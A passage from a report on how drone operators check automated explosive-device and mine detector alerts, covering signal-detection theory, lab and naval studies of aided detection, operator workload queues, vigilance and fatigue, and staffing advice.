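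For recorded images, the most promising approach is to have the operator search the unmarked image first and then show the boxes, if the deadline allows. For live video, boxes with a side list make more sense, because the operator needs to find the object quickly and may need to see it again later.

### Marks in moving video

Most cueing experiments used still images, which remain on the screen while a person checks the mark and then searches the rest. In the road example, a spot stays visible for eight seconds, and the radiologists' extra 4.9 seconds would use up more than half of that. Boxes in video also shift and flicker as the detector's score changes from frame to frame, and movement attracts the eye whether or not the object is dangerous. The experiment with soldiers included this jitter and still found little harm, but its scene stayed in place while people moved through it, whereas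 the whole picture moves in drone video.

Stopping the drone gives the operator more time. *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration* (2025) describes a search-and-rescue system in which a drone stops and raises an alert when a detection passes the higher of two thresholds. If each stop lasted the 20 seconds per alert assumed earlier, stopping for all 104 alerts would take longer than the quadcopter in the Iraq trial could fly, but stopping for only the 13 high-scoring ones would be practical.

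A stop also lets the operator search around the mark, but the drone never stops for a device that the detector has missed. *AegisBench* (2026), a study of software that looks for people in aerial search-and-rescue images, points out that human oversight works when errors are visible, and missed detections are not. It recommends telling operators in which conditions the detector finds almost nothing, and recognising those conditions during the flight. For IED search, that could mean a warning across the whole picture when the light or terrain is unsuitable for the detector, so the operator knows to search as if there were no detector.

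## What the operator adds to the detector's judgement

Checking alerts takes time and attention, so it is worthwhile only if the operator and the detector together do better than the better of the two alone. In laboratory studies, people with a good aid usually do better than people without one, but they often do no better than the aid alone.

### The best that two judges can do

The detector gives each object a score. The operator forms an impression of the same object, which works like a second score. If each is measured in its own standard deviations, devices score higher than harmless objects by an average of d′, the judge's sensitivity. The best way to combine the scores is to multiply each one by the d′ of the judge who gave it and add the results. On this combined score, devices lie above harmless objects by d′ person² + d′ detector². If the two judges' errors are unrelated, the standard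 deviation of the combined score is the square root of that same sum. Dividing one by the other gives

d′ of the pair = √(d′ person² + d′ detector²)

An operator who is worse than the detector can still be worth having. For example, a person with a d′ of 1.5 and a detector with a d′ of 2.0 could together reach √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. If half of all objects were devices, the person alone could be right 77% of the time, the detector 84% and the pair 89%. The gain is larger when false alarms have to be rare. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the detector alone would find 37% of the devices and the pair 57%.

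The condition about unrelated errors matters a great deal. Let r be the correlation between the two judges' errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 means that they always err together. Writing p and q for the two sensitivities, the formula becomes

d′ of the pair = √[(p² + q² − 2rpq) ÷ (1 − r²)]

In the same example, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the pair's best d′ from 2.5 to 2.1. A correlation of 0.75 lowers it to 2.0, the same as the detector alone, so the operator adds nothing.

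Operators and detectors can make the same mistakes in IED search for several reasons. Both work from the same pixels, so a blurred object is unclear to both. People and software alike could mistake more than half of the items in the Oklahoma test field for something harmless. Detectors also learn to repeat the oversights of the people who drew the boxes in their training images. Once a detector's box is on the screen, the operator no longer judges the image independently.

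### How far people fall short of the ideal

*Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* (Bartlett and McCarley, 2017) compared real performance with this ideal. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether a pattern of random dots contained more orange or more blue. The difference was small, as each dot had a 52% chance of being the dominant colour. An aid with a d′ of 3 gave its answer before each pattern appeared. Participants knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, could look for as long as they liked, and learned after each answer whether they had been correct.

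The aid raised accuracy from about 84% to about 90%, and d′ by 0.54. But a participant who had copied the aid every time would have been right 93% of the time.

The researchers then calculated what each participant and the aid could have achieved together under seven ways of combining their judgements.

| How the pair reaches its answer | Predicted d′ minus the d′ people achieved |
| --- | --- |
| Weigh each judge's evidence by that judge's sensitivity (the ideal) | 1.00 |
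| Give both judges' evidence equal weight | 0.92 |
| Hear only yes or no from the aid, and adjust one's own threshold by the best amount | 0.69 |
| Answer yes if either judge does | 0.46 |
| Always follow the better judge | 0.29 |
| When the two disagree, follow the aid 93% of the time | 0.11 |
| When the two disagree, toss a coin | −0.27 |

The coin toss was the only benchmark that people clearly beat. The second row shows that equal weighting would have done nearly as well as the ideal, so the need to judge weights precisely was not what held people back.

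In two of the experiments, the aid gave a number showing how strong its evidence was, as well as a colour. People gained no more from the aid in those experiments than in the one where it gave only a colour. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either. Bartlett and McCarley later changed how the aid presented its evidence in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, and this also had no effect.

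The best explanation seems to be that people move their threshold in the right direction but not far enough. They should have needed much less evidence to answer "yes" after a "yes" from the aid, and much more after a "no". On average they moved the threshold about half as far as they should have. Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues (2023) call this habit sluggish in *Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection*. Another explanation, that people defer to the aid on some trials and ignore it on others, fitted the 2017 data about equally well. But it required every participant to defer at a different rate, with no common tendency, which Bartlett and McCarley found hard to believe.

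The shortfall grows as the aid improves. Bartlett and McCarley, in *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, tested aids that were right 60%, 85% and 96% of the time. The weakest aid did not help, but people came close to using it ideally, because the ideal is to pay little attention to a poor aid. The two better aids did help, but people still gave them too little weight and missed more of the benefit they offered. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found a similar shortfall when people searched images for a target, which is much closer to a drone operator's work than judging coloured dots.

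Copying the aid was a good strategy in the dot experiments because the aid was right 93% of the time, whichever answer it gave. It would be a terrible strategy for drone operators whose detector is right in only 4% of its alerts. But the experiments also found that people combine a machine's evidence with their own badly, even with full information, instant feedback and no time pressure, and this probably applies to drone operators too.

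### Naval mines in sonar images

Knocton and colleagues tested a task more like IED search. Seventy adults from a Canadian university, average age 20, looked at sonar pictures of the seabed and clicked on the mine or on a button marked "no mine". The researchers had added artificial mines to half the pictures and matched them to the noise and shadows of the surrounding seabed. In some blocks of trials, a simulated detector drew a rectangle around suspected mines.

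Each participant practised with feedback and then did four blocks without feedback. Two blocks had 50 pictures each and no aid. The other two had 100 pictures each and used the aid, one at each of the two thresholds described earlier (12% and 24% false alarms, with a d′ of about 2 at both). Half the participants were told which threshold was in use and its false-alarm rate.

| | Share of answers that were correct |
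| --- | --- |
| First block without the aid | 70% |
| Later block without the aid | 84% |
| With the aid, 12% false alarms | 81% |
| With the aid, 24% false alarms | 82% |
| The aid alone, either setting | 83% |

The person and the aid together were no more accurate than the aid alone or a person with some practice. Two judges who each have a d′ of 2.0 and make unrelated errors could together reach 92% accuracy. Even a person who saw only whether there was a rectangle could reach about 90% by adjusting to it well.

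The first and second rows show how easily practice can look like a benefit of the aid. Without the later unaided block, the aid would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 or 12 percentage points. That gain disappears when aided performance is compared with the later unaided block, where people's sensitivity and confidence in their own ability were both significantly higher than with the aid at its 24% setting. Any trial that tests operators first without a detector and then with one is open to the same mistake.

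Telling participants the false-alarm rate did not help them find mines, but it raised their trust in the aid and kept their response bias steady. Response bias is a person's readiness to answer "mine", with zero as neutral and higher numbers meaning more caution. When the aid raised more false alarms, uninformed participants became less cautious, from 1.12 to 1.01, as if mines had become more common. Informed participants barely changed (1.12 and 1.09). The printed script for the informed group pairs the higher false-alarm rate with fewer detected mines, which is backwards. This may be an error in the article, but if participants heard it that way, it could partly explain why their bias stayed steady.

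The bias scores, at around 1.1, also suggest that participants were very cautious, which can't be seen from accuracy alone. If the published averages are on the usual scale, 81% accuracy with that bias means that participants found only about two thirds of the mines and raised almost no false alarms. The aid had marked 78% or 90% of the mines. On that reading, participants were very good at rejecting false alarms but also rejected correct alerts, an exchange a navy would not want. Their sensitivity may have been higher than the aid's even though their accuracy was not.

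The result also looks better than it should because half the pictures contain a mine. With this even split, an accuracy score counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, and a rectangle is far more likely to mark a real mine than an alert in the field would be. Knocton and colleagues add that trained sonar operators would spot the aid's errors more easily than novices do. Trained operators working with the aid could therefore do better than these figures indicate, because an operator who sees why a rectangle is wrong has information that the aid lacked.

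The choice between the two settings made little difference to accuracy here. Similarly, *Quantifying Suboptimal Automation Use* reports that in a simulated baggage search with a 95% reliable aid, false alarms hurt people's performance no more than misses did.

### A second adviser

Some teams have a second analyst as well as a detector. In principle this should help, because a third independent judge adds another squared term to the formula. Adding a second analyst with a d′ of 1.5 to the earlier pair would raise the combined d′ from 2.5 to 2.9.

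In a 2023 experiment at Dalhousie University, 50 students judged 340 sonar pictures. For each picture, they recorded a first impression, saw advice from a detector and from a "co-commander" presented as human, and then made the final decision. The co-commander's advice came from a computer program and was set to be right 73% of the time, while the detector was right about 70% of the time. Most of the detector's errors were false alarms for half the students and misses for the other half.

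Trust in the detector fell over the session by similar amounts in both groups. However, students whose detector raised few false alarms trusted the co-commander more, and only they grew more confident in themselves. The researchers suggest that these students noticed mines the detector had missed and gave themselves and the co-commander the credit. The difference in trust in the co-commander only just reached significance (p = 0.049), so the finding needs to be replicated.

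The published results cover trust and confidence but not how many mines anyone found, so they cannot show whether a second adviser improves detection. People may use a human partner better than a machine. McCarley's *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection* found that a person and an aid combined their judgements much less efficiently than two people did. However, two analysts who look at the same picture with the same boxes on it will share many errors. The second analyst adds more by searching the picture before seeing the boxes or the first analyst's answer.

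### The Missouri experiments

Researchers at the University of Missouri-Rolla made the most direct attempt to measure what an operator adds to airborne mine detection, in work for a US Army system. Software would examine images from an unmanned aircraft and pass on only the areas that seemed to contain a minefield. An operator would then confirm or reject each one. *Simulation Based Performance Modeling for a Warfighter in the Loop* (Rajagopal, Agarwal and Ramakrishnan, 2005) gives the requirements. The software had to detect 95% of minefields with fewer than 0.5 false alarms per square kilometre. The operator had to reduce the false alarms to below 0.1 per square kilometre, again with 95% detection.

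The operator needs a d′ of about 2.5 to keep 95% of the real minefields while rejecting four out of five false ones. This is hard because the false ones are on ground that the software has already wrongly flagged, where harmless objects look most like mines. If the software and the operator each pass 95% of the real minefields that reach them, together they find only 90%.

*Evaluating Operator Performance in Aided Airborne Mine Detection* (Agarwal, 2005) compared the RX detector with 20 people who marked individual mines in thermal images. The images varied in time of day, terrain and type of mine. RX is an anomaly detector, which marks spots that differ statistically from their surroundings without any model of what a mine looks like. Agarwal notes that in earlier studies such detectors, and more sophisticated ones, had done worse than human analysts, whereas in the dot experiments the aid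 did better than the people. An operator who outperforms the detector has good reason to overrule it often.

In the other experiment, ten people looked for whole minefields, with or without the software's marks, a zoom function and a time limit. Reddy and Agarwal (2005), in *Warfighter-in-the-loop*, found that results depended on people's approach. Some looked for individual mines, while others looked for the layout of a minefield or considered whether mines would make sense in that place. Those who concentrated on individual mines raised substantially more false alarms. Brown (2005), in *Mental models in airborne landmine detection*, a thesis on both experiments, also classifies participants as cautious or aggressive, and describes an approach that amounted to trusting the RX detector.

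Shared errors would explain these differences between people. Someone who checks whether a bright spot looks like a mine repeats the software's test on the same pixels, while someone who considers the surroundings uses evidence that a detector of odd spots ignores. This advantage would be somewhat smaller in the planned system, because its software then looked for minefield patterns. Ten people are too few to show how large the effect is, and the analysis relied mainly on video recordings and interviews. A single IED also lacks the pattern of a minefield, so operators would have less context to use.

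Rajagopal and colleagues assumed the fivefold cut in false alerts in their computer simulation. They set the simulated operator to wrongly accept one false alert in five because the requirement specified that rate. The experiments gave them the time people needed to decide and the finding that operators detected 100% of the minefields in the test images. That detection rate is of little use without the matching false-alarm rate, because anyone can find every minefield by accepting every image. About half of the test images contained mines, so accepting one was also a reasonable guess.

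The decision times are more informative. The curves fitted to them average about 30 seconds for images with mines and 19 seconds for those without, over an area of only 50 by 20 metres. The planned system would have shown operators an area seven times as large, so the simulation used decision times two or four times as long. The operator kept up when fewer than 1% of the pieces of ground held minefields and the software wrongly sent the operator fewer than 1.5% of the rest. In the worst case simulated, those figures were 5% and 2.5%, decisions took the longer time, and a piece of ground waited an average of two and a half hours before the operator looked at it.

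### When a check is worth the delay

An operator who dismisses false alarms also dismisses some correct alerts. Raising the detector's threshold has the same two effects without taking anyone's time, so a human check should be compared with a higher threshold. The earlier search had 10,000 objects, five devices and a detector with a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate. If the operator accepts 90% of the correct alerts in that search, the team reports 81% of the devices.

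| | Devices reported, out of 5 | False alarms reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector alone | 4.5 | 100 |
| Detector alone, with a higher threshold | 4.05 | 32 |
| Detector at the original threshold, then an operator with a d′ of 1.5 | 4.05 | 41 |
| Detector at the original threshold, then an operator with a d′ of 2.5 | 4.05 | 11 |

Here d′ measures how well the operator can tell devices from harmless objects among those the detector has marked. The break-even point is a d′ of about 1.8. Below it, the operator spends 35 minutes checking alerts and the team ends up with more false alarms than if someone had raised the detector's threshold. In the Missouri system, a higher threshold alone could have cut false alarms about threefold while still finding the same 90% of minefields, if scores follow bell curves. A fivefold cut by the operator would still have been better than raising the threshold,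 but by much less than a factor of five.

This is consistent with the combination formula, in which even a weak judge helps, because the formula assumes that the pair uses both scores for every object. The operator in the table sees only that there is an alert, and treats one that barely passed the threshold the same as one with a very high score. Showing the operator the score would supply the missing information, but the participants in the dot experiments ignored the numbers they were given.

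The table leaves out any devices that the operator finds on unmarked ground, which matter most where the detector's hit rate is low.

A check adds information when the operator has evidence that the detector did not use. This evidence can come from a different sensor or from a second pass at another angle, which may avoid the shadow or glare that caused an error. It can also come from local knowledge, such as a resident's report that a pipe has been lying in a field for years. Dividing the work so that the operator and the detector each do what they are better at can also work. *The cyborg approach to spotting mines at sea* (Route Fifty, 2015) describes a UC San Diego sonar project in which computer vision filtered the images first, and some of the people who viewed the remaining images did better than the algorithms alone.

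Checking an alert mostly adds delay when the operator has only the same few pixels that the detector used. It adds only delay when the operator accepts almost every alert, as people under time pressure may do.

Some developers want the detector to help decide which alerts a person should check. DroneXL (2026) describes work at the Rochester Institute of Technology on mine detectors that give each detection an uncertainty score, which is higher when the sensor data are noisy or unclear. DroneXL expects this to keep deminers safer but reports no test with operators. A picture that is unclear to the detector is often just as unclear to a person, so having the operator look at it again may achieve little. The score would be more useful if it triggered a lower pass by the drone or the use of a second sensor, which would give the operator new information.

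A team can find out which kind of check it has by using the procedure from the two-adviser experiment. For a sample of test images, including some with devices the detector missed, operators would record one answer before any detector marks appear and a final answer afterwards. The team could then see how often operators and the detector are wrong about the same objects, and whether operators' answers improve when they change them.

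## Workload, boredom and fatigue over a shift

Tests usually measure operators while they are fresh. Later in a shift, the same people may have several alerts waiting, or may have seen nothing but stones for an hour, and either can affect their judgement.

### How alerts fill an hour

The share of an operator's time that alerts take up is

share of time occupied = alerts per hour × seconds per alert ÷ 3,600

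Suppose each video feed produces 15 alerts an hour and the operator needs 40 seconds to check one, including zooming in and replaying a few seconds of video. One feed takes up 10 minutes of every hour, or 17%. Four feeds take up 67% of the hour, and six take up all of it.

An operator who is busy 67% of the time seems to have plenty of slack. But alerts do not arrive at even intervals, and when two come close together, the second has to wait. If alerts arrive at random and checking times vary, the average wait is

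mean wait = [share occupied ÷ (1 − share occupied)] × mean checking time

With four feeds, this gives a wait of 80 seconds. A fifth feed adds 25% more alerts but raises the wait to 200 seconds, because the operator has little spare time to catch up. With six feeds, the queue tends to grow for as long as the flights continue.

| Feeds | Share of time spent on alerts | Mean wait before a check begins | Alerts that wait more than 8 seconds | Time left to search each hour of video |
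| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 17% | 8 s | 14% | 50 min |
| 2 | 33% | 20 s | 29% | 20 min |
| 3 | 50% | 40 s | 45% | 10 min |
| 4 | 67% | 80 s | 62% | 5 min |
| 5 | 83% | 200 s | 81% | 2 min |
| 6 | 100% | no stable average | nearly all | none |

In the earlier road example, a spot stays on the screen for eight seconds. With four feeds, most marked objects would leave the screen before the operator turned to them, so the system would have to save a clip of each one.

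The last column, which assumes that the operator can search only one feed at a time, may matter even more. An operator with four feeds has 20 minutes an hour left after handling alerts, to divide among four hours of video. That gives the operator five minutes per hour of video to search for any device the detector missed.

The waiting times come from a standard M/M/1 queue model. It assumes that alerts arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that checking times follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few very long ones. It also assumes that one operator takes the alerts in order, never drops one and has no other duties. The results are long-run averages, so a queue that starts empty will be shorter early in a flight.

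Real waits could be shorter or longer. If every check took exactly 40 seconds, the average waits would halve, to 40 seconds at four feeds and 100 seconds at five. But alerts over a minefield or a scrap heap come in bursts, which lengthens the queue. People also hurry when they see work piling up, so a short queue can mean either that the operator is keeping up or that they have stopped checking alerts properly.

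Some systems stop the drone at each alert. A hovering drone produces no new alerts, so the queue can't grow without limit, but waiting drains the battery. With 15 alerts per hour of forward flight and otherwise the same assumptions, each of four drones would hover for about 20% of its flight time. With six drones, this rises to about 27%, or nearly seven minutes of a 25-minute flight.

An operator's workload depends on the number of feeds, the alert rate and the time each check takes. The invented road flight used earlier to compare ways of counting errors produced 25 alerts an hour. At 40 seconds per check, three such feeds would fill 83% of the hour, and four would require more than an hour of checking every hour. A ready-made clip that cut each check to 20 seconds would reduce the load as much as halving the number of alerts, without the extra misses that a higher threshold brings.

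Researchers more often measure workload by asking people how hard a task felt. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response*, Saha, Jagadeesha and colleagues (2026) had seven people monitor a simulated rescue drone with and without an AI assistant that interpreted the mission and offered guidance. They rated mental demand, effort and frustration lower with the assistant. But each task lasted about five minutes, too short for a long queue to form or for anyone to get bored.

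### When almost nothing happens

An operator with one feed spends 10 minutes of the hour on alerts and the other 50 looking at ground that almost certainly holds no device. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth found that people watching for brief, occasional signals missed more of them over time, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the research since Mackworth's experiments, in which performance had clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In a later experiment, people watched a clock-like dial for unusual jumps while responding to flashes of light. Performance declined much less among those who got a 30-second interruption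 every five minutes than among those who worked straight through.

Researchers still disagree about whether detection declines because people become worse at telling a target from its surroundings, which is a loss of sensitivity (d′), or because they want more evidence before they report one. In a 1969 experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people saw a row of six discs every two seconds and were asked to report when one was slightly larger. Targets appeared in 2% to 36% of the rows. People became more cautious over time, especially when targets were rare, but their sensitivity did not change. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* cites recent work that also attributes much of the decline to caution. Other experiments, several of them with a continuously moving clock hand, found a loss of sensitivity.

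Klein and Feltmate also discuss a simpler possibility, that people look away or think about something else. While they do, they make neither correct detections nor false alarms, which in the data looks like a mixture of greater caution and poorer sensitivity. Low false-alarm rates in many of these experiments make the explanations harder to separate. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, call the cause an open question after more than 75 years.

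The right remedy depends on why operators miss more devices as a shift goes on. If they become too reluctant to confirm alerts, test images with known devices could remind them that devices do turn up. If their minds wander, a short interruption should help more. If they become less able to see the devices, someone else has to take over.

Feedback helped Mackworth's observers, but giving it after every image strengthens the low-prevalence effect described earlier. Telling operators only how they did on the inserted test images would avoid most of that problem.

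Having more to do does not necessarily keep performance from falling over time. Rann and Almor (2025), in *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios*, tested 123 people in two experiments that combined simulated driving with responding to some signals and ignoring others. Some measures of performance began to fall within about 12 minutes. The timing differed between measures, most clearly when signals came quickly.

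Rann and Almor compare three explanations. Demanding work may use up a limited mental capacity, monotonous work may lower alertness, or people may shift effort towards whatever seems most worth doing. They conclude that all three play a part. This is plausible for a drone operator, who can be overloaded for five minutes over a village strewn with scrap and then bored for the next forty. However, the study tested students for 12 minutes, so it is weak evidence about a whole shift.

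### Two hours with four simulated drones

In a simulation at the University of Central Florida that came closer to an operator's working day, 131 psychology students supervised four drones that flew themselves for two hours. The students judged about 60 images an hour, which matches the number of alerts from four feeds in the example above. Each image expired after 20 or 30 seconds, so judging images could take up at most 42% of the time. Smaller tasks, such as answering messages and clicking on warning lights, added about 60 events an hour.

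An automated aid suggested an answer for every image. It was right 60% of the time for half the students and 86.7% of the time for the others. In the easier task, students counted diamonds among about two dozen symbols. In the harder one, the aid drew red boxes around what it identified as enemy tanks, and students decided whether the boxes were right. Enemy and friendly tanks differed only slightly in size and gun length. Judging those boxes is a lot like checking a detector's alerts, though the students viewed still images and targets were common.

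With the poorer aid, accuracy on the tanks held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered in the last 15 minutes. It was lowest between 90 and 105 minutes, when the drop from the starting level had a standardised effect size of 2.0 (0.8 is usually considered large). With the better aid, the main drop was smaller and came between 60 and 90 minutes. Performance at counting diamonds showed no such sustained decline.

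In laboratory studies, performance usually starts to decline within 20 to 30 minutes, so these students lasted longer. They also found the work undemanding, rating their workload at 32 with the better aid and 40 with the poorer one on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. But their engagement in the task fell sharply. Operators can apparently lose accuracy even when their workload is well below overload.

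Accuracy also fell early in the session, in the second and fourth quarter-hours of the counting task with both aids, but recovered each time. Each quarter-hour had only seven to nine images of each kind, so some periods may have had harder images, which may also partly explain the later fall on the tanks. The recovery at the end suggests that effort was also involved. Students could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and probably tried harder once they knew they would soon be finished.

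Students also agreed less with the aid on the tank images as time went on, especially when they had the less accurate aid. The researchers had predicted that agreement would rise, because accepting the aid's answer saves effort. They suggest that judging the aid's advice had become an extra task, and that tired people stopped doing it. By the end, students were agreeing with the aid less often than it was right. They also left more images unopened after the first 45 minutes.

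The same change would be hard to notice in an IED search. In the earlier example, only 4% of the 104 alerts are correct, so a tired operator who dismissed every alert would be right 96% of the time. To a supervisor reading the log, the operator would seem very good at rejecting false alarms.

Choosing operators by personality is unlikely to solve the problem. None of the five personality traits that the Florida researchers measured reliably predicted performance. *Conscientiousness protects visual search performance from the impact of fatigue* found an advantage for conscientious people, but a team could not use a modest difference between individuals to work out how long any one operator can keep watch.

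### A night without sleep

A break can restore attention after a long watch, but it does little for someone who has not slept. *Summary Final Report for Unmanned Aircraft Systems in Air Carrier Operations* (Nesthus, Fercho and colleagues, 2021), a review for the US Federal Aviation Administration, lists the main causes of fatigue as time of day, lost sleep, long hours awake and workload. Alertness drops markedly between midnight and 6 a.m. After more than 17 hours awake, people perform about as badly as they would with a blood alcohol level of 0.05%. Nesthus and colleagues found little research on drone crews, and most of it concerns military crews.

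The best evidence on fatigue and detector cues comes from the US Navy. Smith and colleagues analysed results from 36 active-duty personnel, trained for the job, who searched sonar images of the seabed during about 24 hours awake. They had four sessions, at 7 a.m., 6 p.m., about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. the next day. Each person did one of the first two sessions without cues and the other three with dashed circles around suspected targets. The cues missed some targets and marked some harmless objects, at rates that the Navy keeps secret.

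| | Rested, no cues | Rested, with cues | After midnight, with cues | Next morning, with cues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main targets found | 79% | 79% | 81% | 78% |
| Time to finish | 89 min | 103 min | 84 min | 73 min |
| How well confidence separated hits from false alarms (0.5 = chance) | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Trust in the cues, from 1 to 7 | not applicable | 3.4 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

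The hit rate barely changed across sessions, and neither did how often participants accepted or rejected cues. They rejected about a fifth of the correct cues throughout. But by the last session they were more confident in their false alarms, while their confidence in hits stayed the same. Naval commanders use these confidence ratings to decide what to send to investigate. A drone operator who is confident in a false alarm could likewise send a disposal team to a harmless object, such as a paint tin.

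The hit rate stayed steady, but nobody searched without cues after midnight, so the study cannot show whether the cues protected anyone from fatigue. Smith and colleagues think expertise and practice explain the result better, because trained personnel in their earlier study kept up their performance through a night without cues. The cues also did not help rested participants find more targets.

The study could easily have missed a small decline. Each session had only five main targets, so one miss lowered a person's score by 20 percentage points, and individual scores varied widely. Practice could also have hidden some of the effect of fatigue, since the session in which participants were most tired always came last. The fall in trust is also hard to attribute to fatigue alone, because participants had by then spent hours dealing with the cues' mistakes. Smith and colleagues favour fatigue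 as the cause, partly because participants did not report feeling more familiar with the system, but they acknowledge that repeated use may have contributed.

Participants also set their own pace: they could stop scrolling, zoom in and return to an earlier spot, and they finished sooner as the night went on. An analyst with recorded drone images can work the same way, but an operator watching live video cannot, and may miss a device during a few seconds of inattention that would have delayed the Navy searchers only slightly.

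For a 2025 dissertation at Clemson University, Snowil Lopes ran four studies in which people inspected structures using a pair of drones, each with its own AI to help find defects. Fatigue lowered people's trust in the system and raised their workload, but none of the studies found a statistically significant difference in error rates between fatigued and rested operators. Less reliable drones also lowered trust and, in two of the studies, led to more errors.

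In *Building Safer Drone Operations*, an article for the trade site DRONELIFE, Ley and Carnaroli (2026) call the dissertation's findings "sobering" and emphasise that even short shifts produced substantial fatigue. This fairly describes how people felt, but Lopes's results do not show that fatigue made them miss defects. Fatigue may still be harmful, because a study can fail to detect a real difference.

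Lopes also recorded signals from a smartwatch and an eye-tracker. Skin conductance, skin temperature and pupil size differed between fatigued and rested operators, so software might one day warn a team that an operator needs relief. Ley and Carnaroli describe research on systems that hand more of the monitoring to automation when the operator tires. That seems risky in IED search. If the detector misses most devices on new ground, relying on it more when the operator is least alert leaves nobody to catch the ones it misses. Slowing the drone or calling a second operator would be safer.

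### Working hours in the Ukraine survey

In a field comparison by Norwegian People's Aid in Ukraine, two survey teams recorded their time by activity from 1 August to 8 September 2025. One team used Spotlight AI to analyse its drone images, and staff reviewed each mark and classed it as confirmed, suspect or removed. The other team examined its images without AI.

| | Team without AI | Team with AI |
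| --- | --- | --- |
| Total person-hours | 323.5 | 326 |
| Flying drones | 13.5 | 27 |
| Analysing drone images | 44.5 | 46 |
| Other activities, not specified | 123.5 | 78 |
| Villages or sites covered | 11 | 4 |
| Confirmed hazardous areas | 2 | 2 |
| Their combined size | 18,655 m² | 39,072 m² |
| Hazardous area identified per person-hour | 58 m² | 120 m² |

The last row shows the doubling mentioned earlier, which is hard to interpret given the other rows. Each team found two areas and took about 162 person-hours per area, so the difference comes entirely from the sizes of those four areas. Leaving out the unspecified activities reduces the advantage from 2.1 times to about 1.7 times.

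The time spent on images is more informative about workload. The team with AI flew twice as long as the other team but spent almost the same time analysing its images. It needed 1.7 hours of analysis per hour of flying, compared with 3.3 for the other team. If the two teams took images at a similar rate, AI may have roughly halved the analysis time needed per hour of flying. But the teams worked at different sites, and a cluttered field takes longer to analyse than an easy one. The comparison also did not test whether the faster analysis missed more devices.

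Norwegian People's Aid also reviewed a year of its surveys. Staff used AI at 13.4% of sites, and those sites accounted for 76.4% of the hazardous area identified. The AI may not be the reason for this high share, since teams could have used it mostly where they already expected contamination. The AI system's records could also include the same land twice, once for the survey and again when a clearance team returned to it. In September 2024, the records showed more hazardous area than the organisation had identified in total that month.

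By October 2025, the organisation had processed more than a million images with Spotlight AI and confirmed over 17,625 pieces of evidence, or about one for every 57 images. It did not publish how many marks staff removed, so readers cannot calculate how much of the 46 hours was spent on false alarms.

A team working from recorded images can spread the work over quiet weeks and divide a large batch into short sessions, neither of which is possible with a live feed. When snow stopped the drones in January and February 2025, for example, staff analysed a backlog of older surveys.

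### Feeds, watches and breaks

No published experiment appears to have varied the number of feeds in a search for explosive devices. The load calculation is therefore the best guide, as long as a team replaces the invented numbers with its own. The number of operators it needs is

operators = feeds × alerts per hour per feed × seconds per alert ÷ (3,600 × highest acceptable share of time)

Six feeds that each produce 15 alerts an hour need two operators if alerts are to take up no more than half of each operator's time. If each operator takes three feeds, an alert waits 40 seconds on average. If both take alerts from one shared queue, the average wait falls to about 13 seconds, because neither sits idle while alerts wait for the other. However, the operator who opens an alert may not have been watching that road, and so may not know what the surrounding ground looks like.

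Even two operators on six feeds would have only 10 minutes to search each hour of video. If the team expects operators to find devices that the detector has missed, one live feed per person is a more defensible limit, and a pilot who also checks alerts should have no more than one. The Florida simulation used four drones, but it does not support a higher limit because the students judged still images that the system had already selected and did not have to search continuous video for anything it had missed.

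For recorded images, the total amount of work matters much more than the number of feeds. The 180 false alarms estimated earlier for 360 hectares would take two hours to dismiss at 40 seconds each. Searching the unmarked parts of the images would take much longer, and a plan that allows time only for the alerts leaves no time for that search.

The evidence on watch length is just as indirect. Performance in laboratory studies usually declines within 20 to 30 minutes, and the Florida students with the poorer aid began to decline after about 45 minutes. The trained Navy personnel showed no clear decline in sessions that averaged 73 to 103 minutes with cues, but they could pause at any time. Rotating operators on live video every 30 to 45 minutes would be a cautious choice, though this range is extrapolated from other tasks. A noisy feed with constant alerts may require shorter watches.

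Small quadcopters already impose a similar limit, because they can't fly for long. The aircraft in the Iraq trial had to land after 20 to 25 minutes. During a battery change, the operator can look away from the screen without missing anything. Operators lose this break when a team keeps a second drone ready to take over immediately, or uses a larger aircraft that can fly for hours.

Breaks during a flight need planning. The 30-second interruptions that helped people watch a dial would leave 150 metres of road unwatched if the drone kept flying at 5 metres per second, so the drone has to stop or a second person has to watch. Two operators can also swap roles, with one flying while the other searches, although flying doesn't relieve the fatigue of someone who has been awake all night.

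Involving operators more in the result may also help. In a 32-minute drone simulation, people became worse at spotting threat warnings over the session. The decline disappeared in a follow-up that let participants act on each detection themselves. An operator who requests the closer pass and hears what the disposal team found might stay alert longer than one who only clicks "accept" or "reject". Nobody seems to have tested this with IED alerts, where real finds may be days apart.

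Shift schedules matter as well as breaks. Nesthus and colleagues review studies of military drone crews that found more fatigue when shifts rotated quickly than when they rotated slowly, probably because people had too little chance to catch up on sleep. In a 60-minute simulated sonar watch with 35 people at a US submarine base, those who had slept longer were more accurate. This is a correlation, but it fits the rest of the evidence on sleep.

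Regulations give teams limited help with workload and fatigue. DRONELIFE (2026) reports that European drone regulations revised in June 2026 require a structured risk assessment, which should, in principle, take workload into account. It says standards for fatigue limits on long flights beyond the pilot's sight still have to develop. According to Ley and Carnaroli, well-run commercial fleets already limit shifts, rotate crews and schedule rest days even where no law requires it. They cite a power-line inspection company where fatigue-related incidents fell by 20% after it introduced such measures together with training. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell from that figure which measure helped, or whether incidents would have fallen anyway.

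Supervisors should relieve operators at fixed times rather than wait for errors to rise or rely on the operators' own judgement. Missed devices may never show up in the records, and the Navy participants were more confident in their mistakes after a night awake.

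## Trust in the detector and how displays affect it

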